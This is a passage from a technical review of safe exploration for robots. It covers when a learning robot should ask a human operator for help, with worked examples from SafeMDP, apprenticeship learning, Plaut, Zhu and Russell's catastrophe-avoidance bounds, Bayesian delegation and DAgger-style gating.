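The robot then decides where to measure. A visit is useful only if a good reading could prove another square safe, so for this step the algorithm uses the top of each range. For B this gives 9 − 2 = 7, so a reading there could prove C and E safe. For D it gives 8 − 2 = 6, which could prove E safe. A reading in A couldn't prove any other square safe, because 7.5 − 4 = 3.5. The algorithm picks B over D because B has the wider range. Suppose the robot drives to B and the range narrows to between 6.5 and 7.5. Now 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, which proves C and E safe before the robot has entered either. A range of 5 to 6 would not have proved either safe, and the robot would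 have tried D next.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if all the assumptions hold, the robot explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, and has at most a small probability δ of ever entering an unsafe state. The proof requires a very cautious setting:

β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of measurements, B reflects how rough the measured quantity may be, and γ_t is the most information t measurements could give about it. If γ_t is only 1 and δ is 1%, β is about 99,000 after ten measurements. The bottom of the range is then more than 300 standard deviations below the best estimate, so hardly any real floor would pass.

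In the experiment, they set β to 2, which puts the lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. If the Gaussian process is right, roughly 8% of true values lie below that bound. They chose this value to aim for safety at each step rather than over the whole journey, and say that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same.

The test area was a 120-by-70-metre stretch of simulated Martian terrain, again with a crater. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored whether it could get back soon got stuck, and one that ignored steepness eventually attempted an unsafe slope. A version that always measured the most uncertain safe spot, whether or not that was useful, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The researchers had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good coverage. A robot in an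 unfamiliar building would need the right settings before it had any mistakes to learn from.

A robot can reasonably assume that floor grip changes smoothly from place to place, except at the edge of a spill. This assumption works poorly for people, because an empty square can be next to an occupied one and people move. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, address this with a robot that learns how a person moves and reacts. The robot may choose an action for what it would reveal about the person. A safety controller then replaces that action with the nearest one that keeps enough distance, and the required distance grows with the robot's uncertainty about where the person will go next.

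In simulation, some ways of exploring improved the robot's model of the person and enlarged the set of states it could safely enter. The controller allows only actions with an estimated probability of at least 99.7% of satisfying the safety constraint. Breaking the constraint does not necessarily cause a collision, but the permitted 0.3% chance of breaking it is far above one in 100,000. The 0.3% limit also holds only if the robot correctly estimates its uncertainty about a person it is still learning to model.

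### Learning from demonstrations without deliberate exploration

A robot can also avoid visiting strange states just to see what happens there. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after enough demonstrations it can match its teacher without any deliberate exploration. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The operator demonstrates the task several times, and the robot records the states and actions.
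2. The robot fits a model of how the world responds, using all the data collected so far.
3. It works out the best policy in that model and runs it on the real machine.
4. If the policy does about as well as the operator, the robot stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

The proof relies on the model being accurate in the states the operator usually visits, which makes its estimate of her policy's performance accurate too. The robot could have chosen her policy, so the one it did choose must perform at least as well according to the model. If that policy does clearly worse than hers in reality, the model must be wrong about some of the states the robot has just visited. The failed runs therefore provide data where the model is wrong, and each part of the model can be badly wrong only a limited number of times before the data correct it.

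For a system with |S| states and |A| actions, the number of iterations N satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N ≤ (32HR/α) · [log(4/δ) + (64H⁴R²|S|³|A|/α²) · log(64H²R|S|³|A|/(αδ))]

where H is the number of steps in a run, R the largest reward per step and α the permitted shortfall from the operator's performance. The bound is polynomial, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by a little over eight, whereas an exponential bound would square. The absolute numbers are enormous. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1, a shortfall of 1 and a δ of 5%, the bound comes to about 8 trillion iterations, and the proof requires about 445,000 runs in each. A real system would need far fewer, because the proof has to cover the worst possible case.

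The robot can do serious damage even if the number of iterations is limited, because in every iteration before the last, the real machine runs a policy that turns out worse than the operator's. Suppose the workshop robot needs 20 iterations of ten runs each. If it drops its load in a tenth of these 200 runs, the loss is 100 units, the same as for 100 demonstrations, and may well be worth accepting. If each run also has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting someone, the expected loss from collisions is another 2,000 units. The stopping test wouldn't reveal this risk, since ten runs of such a policy would pass without a collision 99.9% of the time.

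A policy designed to do the job well tends to be gentler than one designed to learn, which is the practical case for the method. Abbeel and Ng tested dozens of such policies on a model helicopter, and none of them deliberately jerked it back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight by hand, pushed the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air. Exploration can therefore be dangerous even when a human is in control.

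### Asking only for what is hard to discover

Abbeel and Ng's robot gets all its demonstrations at the start, including some of things it could easily have learned alone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, reserve demonstrations for knowledge that would take too long to discover. In their example, a teacher can open a combination lock with n switches in one demonstration, while a learner alone may need 2ⁿ attempts, which is over a million for 20 switches.

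Walsh and colleagues' method draws on a theory called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. A KWIK learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a polynomial limit. An older theory limits the number of wrong predictions instead. The method combines the two, so the learner may answer "I don't know" about some things and make a limited number of mistakes about others.

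Neither count includes the damage the robot could do by trying an unknown action. When the learner answers "I don't know", the planner assumes that the unknown action leads to the highest possible reward, so the robot tends to try it. This is efficient if a bad outcome wastes only one attempt. But if the unknown action is driving past the workbench, the robot tends to do it because the outcome is unknown, even though it could cause serious damage.

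The rule for giving demonstrations has a similar weakness. Before each attempt, the robot reports the total reward it expects. The teacher knows what her own policy would earn, and demonstrates only if the robot's estimate is lower by more than a set margin. If the robot is too confident, she lets it act and learn from its mistakes. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations therefore depends only on the mistakes that make the robot too pessimistic. But a robot that wrongly believes a dangerous route is safe will report a high expected reward, so the teacher won't give it a demonstration.

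The method saves demonstrations when mistakes do little damage. In one simulation, the robot had to stack blocks without knowing when each action was possible or how often it worked. In 28 of 30 trials, it needed only one demonstration to learn when the actions were possible, and it learned the success rates by itself. A learner that never explored kept receiving demonstrations for several more episodes. A learner that relied on exploration received none, because its predicted performance was always high, and it spent most of its time testing possible conditions for its actions. In a second simulation, the learner that combined demonstrations with exploration copied its teacher's way of hunting a monster and also discovered that picking berries, which the teacher had ignored, earned a reward.

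Walsh and colleagues state that they consider demonstrations far more burdensome than the robot's own steps. In the break-even rule, they assume that c is much larger than p·D. That assumption holds for dropped loads when the operator is busy, but not for collisions with people.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate how people learn dangerous skills with a beginner flying a model helicopter. The beginner lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough that it would land safely if the engine were switched off. The beginner is still quite likely to make a mistake, but the mistake does less damage.

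The break-even rule shows how much this can change the decision. In the collision model from the first section, energy is proportional to the square of speed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the cost of hitting someone is proportional to energy, and that the chance of doing so on the detour is one in 10,000 at any speed. With an infallible operator and a demonstration at 1 unit, the figures are:

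| Speed | Cost of a collision | Break-even probability | Expected loss on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Half | 25,000 | 0.00004 | 2.5 |
| One fifth | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.4 |
| One tenth | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At full or half speed, the robot should call the operator. At one fifth of its speed, the expected loss is 0.4 units. Even if the slow pass adds 0.3 units for lost time, acting has a lower expected loss than asking, and the robot gains its own experience of the route. The table only illustrates how the decision changes with speed, because the severity of real injuries doesn't follow energy this closely, especially when someone is pinned against a wall. Slowing down should also reduce the chance of a collision, because both the robot and the person have more time to react.

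Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built a robot that slows down by itself when it is unsure. Several neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the robot's data, look at a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. Each outputs a score for how likely a collision is. They tend to agree in familiar surroundings and disagree in new ones, so the spread of their scores serves as a measure of model uncertainty. The planner then adds a penalty to each plan:

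penalty = L(m + λ·s) · w · v²

where m is the average score, s its standard deviation, v the speed, and λ and w are weights set by the designer. The function L turns a score into a probability. An average score of −4 corresponds to a collision probability of 1.8% if the networks agree. If the standard deviation is 2 and λ is also 2, the score rises to 0 and the probability to 50%. The robot would then have to slow to about a fifth of its speed to bring the penalty back to where it was.

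The researchers tried this on a real quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. In each experiment, a human pilot first flew it six times, crashing twice, and then the robot controlled 100 flights. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the robot recorded this as a collision. Over five experiments with each version, the version that accounted for its uncertainty collided substantially less often, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach the target speed.

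The benefit was smaller for a radio-controlled car that the researchers allowed to crash at full speed. In about 15 minutes of driving per experiment, the version that took uncertainty into account had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the version that did not. Both versions still collided in about 30% of runs at the end of training. Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice, and the networks were tiny by present standards, so the results are better evidence of the method's effect than of how well it could work today.

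Their simulations help explain why measuring uncertainty matters. Giving collisions a larger weight did not by itself make training safer, probably because a network can predict a near-zero chance of collision in a place it has never seen, and multiplying that chance by a larger weight makes little difference. Adding the same amount of caution everywhere didn't work well either. Small amounts did not improve safety, and a large amount made the quadrotor safer but far too slow. Kahn and colleagues also warn that a robot that overestimates its uncertainty may remain too cautious permanently, because it never gathers the experience that would show it could go faster.

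What a robot learns at low speed may not hold at high speed. In one sequence from the quadrotor experiments, the robot avoided the obstacle when flying slowly but hit it when flying faster. It avoided the obstacle at high speed only after another round of training. A loaded workshop robot also needs more room to stop when it speeds up, and its load may start to sway. It would need to increase its speed in small steps and treat each new speed as partly unfamiliar.

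A controller can also reduce damage by capping the force the motors apply and stopping the arm when it meets unexpected resistance. This helps most when the arm traps somebody against a surface, and much less when it holds a blade. A cap also limits what the robot can learn, because a robot that may not use much force cannot learn to lift a full drum.

### Backup policies and simulators

Some methods let the robot try things freely until it gets close to danger, then hand control to a *backup policy*, often called a recovery policy, which stops the robot or brings it back to a safe state. Turchetta and colleagues describe García and Fernández's approach as depending on a policy known in advance to be safe. Braking may be enough for a cart on a level floor, but a quadrotor that stops its motors falls, and an arm that freezes while holding a drum over someone's head leaves that person in danger.

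The robot must also detect the danger in time. Kahn and colleagues point out that a network trained to recognise unsafe actions may classify an unfamiliar situation as safe and never trigger the backup policy, and that the backup policy must be able to recover from whatever state the robot is in. A successful recovery replaces a collision with a brief interruption, which lowers D as well as the chance of harm. If either the warning or the recovery can fail, the robot has to include that possibility when it compares acting with asking.

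In a simulator, D is close to zero, so the robot has no safety reason to ask for help. Rigter notes that reinforcement learning usually needs a simulator because it explores extensively and at random. But a perfectly accurate simulator is impossible to build in many real settings, so a policy trained in simulation avoids damage during learning but may fail on the real robot.

Such failures can have a systematic cause, which Rigter describes in programs that learn a model from a fixed set of data and then look for the best policy in that model. Without a safeguard, the policy learns to exploit the model's errors in situations the data did not cover. If drums never slip in the simulated workshop, for example, the robot may learn to swing them round corners at full speed. One of Rigter's remedies trains the model to make pessimistic predictions about actions outside the data, which discourages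 the policy from relying on those actions.

Abbeel and Ng observe that when a controller works in simulation but fails on the machine, designers usually adjust the simulator until it correctly predicts the failure. Each error found this way requires at least one real failure. A few dropped loads are acceptable if they improve the simulator, but where a failure could injure the person at the workbench, the missing data would have to come from slow passes with an unloaded robot or from the operator's demonstrations.

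## Can a robot ask less and less often and still avoid irreparable damage?

A robot that records every demonstration should need to ask less often over time. Ideally its *asking rate*, the share of steps in which it hands over to the operator, would fall towards zero without the robot becoming dangerous. Theorists have proved that nobody can guarantee this in general. They have also found assumptions that make it possible, although some are hard to check on a real robot.

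### Getting through every step

The break-even rule applies to one task at a time, but small risks add up over many tasks. Suppose the workshop robot acts alone on every task, with a chance of hitting someone of just under one in 100,000 each time. It has about a 99% chance of getting through a day's 1,000 tasks without hitting anyone. Over a million tasks, or 1,000 days' work, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

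In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell study this overall chance. At each step t, their robot observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks. If it asks, the operator shows it what she would do in that situation, and her action counts as the robot's own. Each action has a payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t), which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

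μ_1(x_1, y_1) · μ_2(x_2, y_2) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The robot's *regret* is the product the operator would have achieved in the same situations, minus the robot's own. A regret of 0 means the robot is as safe as the operator, and a regret of 1 means the operator was certain to avoid catastrophe and the robot was certain to cause one.

Most theory about learning on the job requires only that the average regret per step fall to zero, which allows total regret to keep growing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require total regret to fall to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A robot set up for a longer job must therefore be safer at each step.

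In this model, the robot never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the operator's answers. After it passes the workbench safely, it can observe that nobody got hurt, but not whether the chance of an accident was one in ten or one in a million.

### Why asking rarely can fail

If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the asking rate falls to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case the regret then approaches 1 as the job gets longer, which means the robot is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the operator would certainly have avoided one. This is true even if the robot knows in advance every situation it will meet.

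The proof constructs a world in which answers are of little use. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, such as a position along a wall, and the robot has two actions. The wall has many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the other is slightly dangerous in the middle and harmless at the edges. A separate coin flip for each section determines which action is safe, so the robot learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

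Suppose there are 25,000 sections and the danger can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. The probability that the wrong action causes a catastrophe then peaks at 1/50,000 in the middle of a section and averages 1/100,000. Over a million steps, the robot asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section. It spends about 960,000 steps in the other 24,000 sections, where it has no information and guesses wrong about half the time. The expected number of catastrophes over those 480,000 wrong steps is 4.8, so the probability that the robot avoids a catastrophe for all million steps is e^(−4.8), or about 0.8%.

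No single step in this example looks alarming, because the average risk of a wrong action equals the workshop's break-even probability for a collision.

There must be enough sections that most go without a question, but few enough that the mistakes still add up. If there were only 500, the robot could ask in all of them. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would be so mild that a robot that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A number that meets both requirements always exists when the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

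The theorem shows that a robot that seldom asks cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every possible world. Any such guarantee has to assume something about the world or the operator. The theorem does not show that most robots that seldom ask will cause a catastrophe, because a real wall is unlikely to have a safe side that flips at random thousands of times.

### Two assumptions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell make two. The first is *local generalization*, which means that what the operator does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

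|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here π^m(x) is the operator's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, each described by n numbers. The left-hand side is the difference in safety between using her action for x and using her action for x′ when the robot is in x. If L is 1 and the two situations are 0.001 apart, using her action for x′ instead raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001.

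This is not enough by itself, because the wall satisfies it. The second assumption is that the operator's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible way to assign one of two actions to each situation. For example, the class of policies that slow down whenever a person is closer than some fixed distance has a VC dimension of 1, because none of these policies slows down for a distant person and speeds past a near one. The class of policies for the wall has a VC dimension of 25,000, one for each section, and this number grows with the length of the job.

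A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations arise with some randomness. If an opponent can choose each situation, a finite *Littlestone dimension* is enough. This is the largest number of mistakes that such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give an algorithm that works for some classes whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, including the slow-down policies above, so a finite Littlestone dimension is not always necessary.

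A simple policy alone is not enough either. Suppose the operator does the same thing everywhere except on one short stretch of floor, where a single wrong action is certain to cause a catastrophe. Her policy belongs to a very simple class, with VC dimension 2. But a robot that rarely asks will probably never ask on that stretch, and it will eventually drive there. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use this example to prove that, without local generalization, the regret again approaches 1.

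### How the algorithm works

With both assumptions in place, a fairly simple algorithm makes the regret and the asking rate both fall to zero as T grows:

1. Before starting, the robot makes a finite list of policies that approximates every policy the operator might be following. Each policy on the list gets the same weight.
2. At each step, the robot asks with a fixed probability p, however familiar the situation is. It then reduces the weight of the policies that disagree with the operator's answer.
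3. If it does not ask, it picks a policy from the list at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action this policy recommends.
4. It searches its records for the most similar situation in which the operator took that same action. If even this one is further away than a set distance, the robot asks and adds the answer to its records. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

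The second and third steps are a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, and limit how many mistakes the robot makes. The fourth step limits how bad each mistake can be, because local generalization means that a borrowed action raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the set distance.

For a job of a million steps in which one number describes each situation, p is 10% and the set distance is 0.0001. Most of the questions come from the second step, so the robot asks mainly to check its general idea of the operator's policy, and much less often because it has met something new.

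### What the bounds amount to

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected values are at most

regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ)

where d is the dimension of the policy class, D the distance between the two most different situations the robot meets, and σ a number up to 1 that measures how evenly the situations are spread. (When an opponent picks the situations, σ drops out.) For a million steps, the powers of T alone give:

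| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

These figures show only how the bounds scale, and for a job of a million steps the bounds may guarantee nothing. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so even if d, σ and D are all 1, the bound for n = 1 rises to nearly 1.5 million questions, which a robot would satisfy even if it asked at every step. For n = 10, the regret bound rises above 7, although regret cannot exceed 1.

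They become useful only very slowly as T grows. Going by the power of T alone, the asking rate falls to 10% after a million steps for n = 1 and after 10⁴² steps for n = 10. This happens because covering a space with many dimensions takes many questions, and a robot that works among people needs far more than ten numbers to describe its surroundings.

The length of a step also matters. If each step is a whole task, the 100,000 questions are spread over 1,000 days. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, and the operator would have to answer a question every second.

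The designer fixes p at the start based on the planned length of the job, and it doesn't fall while the robot is working. Only robots with longer jobs get a lower p.

For n = 1, Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give an algorithm whose bounds have explicit constants. The robot divides the range of situations into intervals of width 1/g, asks on its first visit to each and repeats the answer on later visits. After T/g visits to an interval, it splits the interval in half and asks once in each half. If the operator's policy consists of at most K stretches, each with a single action, the robot asks at most (D + 4) · g questions and its regret is at most 2LKT/g².

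Suppose the distance to the nearest person is all that matters in the workshop, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that the operator slows down below some distance. Her policy then has two stretches. With L = 1 and a million tasks, and the workshop's penalties of 1 unit for a demonstration and 100,000 for a collision, the choice of g has these effects:

| g | Questions, at most | Added chance of a collision, at most | Expected loss, at most |
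|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 27,000 | 0.14 | 40,700 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.04 | 54,000 |
| 31,600 | 158,000 | 0.004 | 158,400 |

Asking on every task would use up a million units, so all three settings are a large improvement. The first has nearly the lowest expected loss that these bounds allow, with an asking rate under 3%. But with it, the robot has up to a one-in-seven chance of hitting someone within 1,000 days. A manager who finds that unacceptable would have to count a collision as a loss of more than 100,000 units, or limit the total risk directly.

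### Doing the job as well as staying safe

A robot that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a robot could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it has only one attempt. The first model also compares the robot with the operator only in situations the robot encountered, so it does not account for whether the operator would have avoided them.

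Plaut and colleagues answered this question in a 2025 manuscript, which names an editor, Laurent Orseau, but no journal, so readers should treat it as a preprint. They measure the robot's regret as how much more total reward the operator earns than the robot when each starts from the same state and acts separately. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if the operator goes to Heaven and the robot goes to Hell, the robot's regret over T time steps is T − 1, which is nearly the largest possible.

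The algorithm is similar to the earlier one, and under the same two kinds of assumption it keeps both the number of questions and the lost reward below a multiple of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, that power of T is about 32,000. The bound on regret for avoiding catastrophe changes to T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is about 0.03 in the same case. These bounds allow fewer questions than the first algorithm's but more risk. For n = 10, the two powers are about 530,000 and 0.53, hardly better than before.

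The robot never sees a payoff, so its behaviour cannot depend on how catastrophe is defined. A guarantee that holds for one definition therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. The proof by Plaut and colleagues uses definitions based on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A robot that is safe under all these definitions must pass through much the same states as the operator would have. If it also chooses similar actions there, it earns nearly the same reward.

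They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Making the list of policies takes too much computation, and the robot must observe everything relevant and measure perfectly how far each situation is from the recorded ones. The robot also learns only by asking, so they suggest that demonstrations recorded beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### Agents that keep several hypotheses

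Other researchers use Bayesian inference instead of a measure of similarity. Their agents update the probabilities of a list of hypotheses about the world or the operator, much as Cohn and colleagues' agent did. This requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, and the calculation is often impossible in practice.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an agent a finite set of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the operator behaves. The agent picks one at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for it. It drops hypotheses whose probability becomes very low. Before each action, if any remaining hypothesis implies that the operator would never take that action in the current situation, the agent asks.

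The operator must never take an action that leads into a trap, a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. In every state, her probability of taking the best action must also exceed some minimum ε. She can otherwise perform poorly. The agent may end up doing better than she does, whereas the algorithms above aim only to match her.

Kosoy's bounds use a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The bound on the lost share of reward shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of questions grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If a million steps matter, these factors are about 0.03 and 32. But both bounds also increase steeply with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the loss bound is multiplied by at least 72, which takes it above the maximum possible loss of 1, and the bound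 on questions rises to about 12,000. The bounds also apply only if the number of states is finite, so given enough time the agent could ask in every state.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop reward and have the agent only imitate the operator. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any of the most probable models of the operator assigns to it. It takes each action with that lowest probability and asks for a demonstration with the remaining probability, which is zero when the models agree. Suppose one model predicts that the operator will pass a person on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, while another predicts 50% for each side. The agent then goes left with a probability of 50%, goes right with 30% and asks with 20%.

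They prove that the probability of asking converges to zero "in mean cube", meaning that the expected value of its cube converges to zero. They also prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the operator in control throughout, its probability with the agent in control has an upper limit. Nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand, because the limit applies to anything the operator hardly ever does, such as hitting people. The result allows for operators who act partly at random and for worlds that never reset, but it holds only with high probability.

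In a toy example, the agent imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered 531,441 possible models of her habits. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. It therefore asked on 1.5% of steps, or about 4% counting only the steps in which a client wanted a recommendation. But the true model was always among those it considered, and a client is much easier to describe than a workshop.

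The designer also has to choose the probability below which the agent ignores a model. Cohen and colleagues advise setting this threshold a few orders of magnitude below the initial probability of the operator's true policy, though the designer can only estimate that probability.

An agent that pursues reward can get similar protection from pessimism. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that adds models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

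For example, the workshop robot might assign probability 0.90 to a world where the person at the workbench stays put, 0.08 to one where he steps back into the aisle, and 0.02 to others. Driving past is worth 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, and waiting is worth 0.5 in both. If β is 0.85, the robot considers only the first world and drives past. If β is 0.95, it considers the first two. Driving past is then worth 0.1 in the worst case and waiting is worth 0.5, so the robot waits.

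To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly picks one model of the world and one of the operator, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the value the operator would achieve. It asks if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. For example, if the estimate is 0.8, the worst-case value is 0.5 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of asking. The agent always asks if its worst-case value is zero.

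Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the operator, while its probability of asking approaches zero. These results describe behavior in the limit, so a designer cannot use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask in its first year. The safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime. For any event in a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if they cannot describe the event precisely.

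That protection covers only events that have never happened, so if the operator clips someone's elbow with the arm even once, the guarantee no longer applies to that kind of event. β may also have to be extremely high. To be sure of including a world-model with a probability of one in 100,000, a designer would have to set β to at least 0.99999, and a robot that considers so many bad possibilities may find little worth doing on its own.

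In all these models, each question the agent asks is about a single action. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues instead let the agent ask for rollouts, which continue from the current state and so resemble a demonstration of the next part of the task. Plaut, Zhu and Russell explain that the bounds on regret and on the number of rollouts depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both bounds grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the agent may never become self-sufficient.

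### Similar images, opposite actions

On a physical robot with a camera, local generalization implies that the operator's action for one image is safe for a similar one. The operator can still take opposite actions in two similar images. If a pillar stands in the middle of a wide aisle, the operator may pass it on the left in one image and on the right in an almost identical one. This doesn't violate the assumption, because both sides are safe. The assumption fails only when an action copied from a similar image is dangerous.

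Comparing images pixel by pixel makes such failures likely. In a grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a hand appearing in the robot's path might change a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.5 each. This moves the image a Euclidean distance of 10. If the room lights brighten every pixel by 0.05, the image moves 11.2. The image with the hand is therefore closer to the original than the one with brighter lights, although only the hand requires the robot to stop.

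Plaut and colleagues anticipate this objection with a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, a good description of the images should place the two spots far apart. They add that the robot doesn't need an explicit description, only a way to tell how far the present situation is from those it has recorded. But for these distances to prevent damage, the robot must in effect already know which differences are dangerous. For example, it would have to treat the presence of a hand as a large change before anyone had shown it that hands can be injured.

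A larger L can allow for abrupt changes, but it weakens the guarantee. At the edge of a loading dock, for example, a few centimetres separate a safe position from a fall. If this requires an L of 100 instead of 1, the power-of-T estimate for n = 1 rises from 0.01 to 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

No measure of distance helps if the camera cannot detect the difference between two situations. A full drum and an empty one may look identical, but an operator who filled the drum herself knows to lift it slowly. To the robot, she appears to act differently in the same situation, so her policy is not a function of what the robot observes. A sensor that weighed the drum would solve this problem, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

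*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that robots often cannot copy a human exactly, which undermines the assumption that the operator's policy belongs to a class the robot can learn. A self-driving car at a junction may fail to recognise hand gestures that a human driver would understand. A robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg close to a hole but be unable to insert it as a person would. Even if the operator demonstrates by remote control on a robot of the same model, wear and small manufacturing differences can make the two machines behave differently.

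More demonstrations do not remove errors of this type. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a learner bound to make some mistakes has to interact with the world to find out which ones have serious consequences. A robot that can injure people should not find out that way. It can keep asking in situations where it cannot copy the operator, if it recognises them, but then its asking rate will not fall to zero. If one task in fifty depends on a gesture the robot cannot read, it will always have to ask in about 2% of its tasks.

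## How does a robot notice that it should ask?

The algorithms with provable limits on damage need to measure how far a new situation is from the recorded ones, which is hard to do with camera images. In practice, robots use a *gate*, a rule or learned component that decides moment by moment whether the robot acts or asks. The gate monitors something easier to measure, such as how much several versions of the policy disagree, and calls the operator when that number crosses a threshold. The gate can prevent damage only if it calls while the operator still has time to step in.

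### Why copying fails off the demonstrated path

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is plain copying, or behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the operator's action in each recorded situation. If this policy lets the workshop robot drift 20 centimetres towards the shelves, the robot may drift further, because the operator never drove that close to them and the recordings contain no example of steering back.

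Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the operator visits, it can average as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

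Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the operator's actions in situations that the robot itself reaches:

1. The operator demonstrates the task, and a program fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy and records every situation it gets into.
3. The operator supplies the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The program adds her answers to all the earlier data, fits a new policy and returns to step 2.

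Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the total cost of the best of these policies exceeds the operator's by at most u·T·ε plus a constant. ε is the error rate in situations the robot reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes every later action. If the operator can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and errors no longer compound. If the wrong action wrecks the machine, u can be as large as T. The bound is then no better than the one for plain copying, so the guarantee is useful only when mistakes can be repaired.

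With DAgger, the robot also makes its mistakes on the real machine, and the operator has to supply an action for every step. In a variant called HG-DAgger, she watches the robot and takes over when she sees trouble, which takes all her attention. If a gate decides when the robot asks for help, she can do other work until it asks.

### Disagreement

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a gate that hands control of a learning car to a reference driver whenever a classifier predicts that the car cannot drive safely. This lets the car collect data over long drives without crashing.

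Acting "safely" here means acting much as the reference driver would. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explains how the classifier learns to judge this. For each situation with a recorded operator action, a program labels the situation unsafe if the robot's choice differs from the operator's by more than a set distance. The classifier trains on these labels, then outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each new situation. The robot asks if the number is at least 0.5.

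This gate can trigger before any harm occurs, because the classifier needs only the current situation, not the result of the action. But the size of a disagreement is a poor measure of danger. A route ten centimetres from the operator's is harmless in an empty aisle but may be dangerous beside the workbench.

SafeDAgger also tends to return control to the robot too early, because it uses the same imperfect classifier to decide when the operator can stop. LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's rule for asking but changes the rule for resuming control. While the operator is in control, the robot can compare the action it would have chosen with hers, and it resumes only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold.

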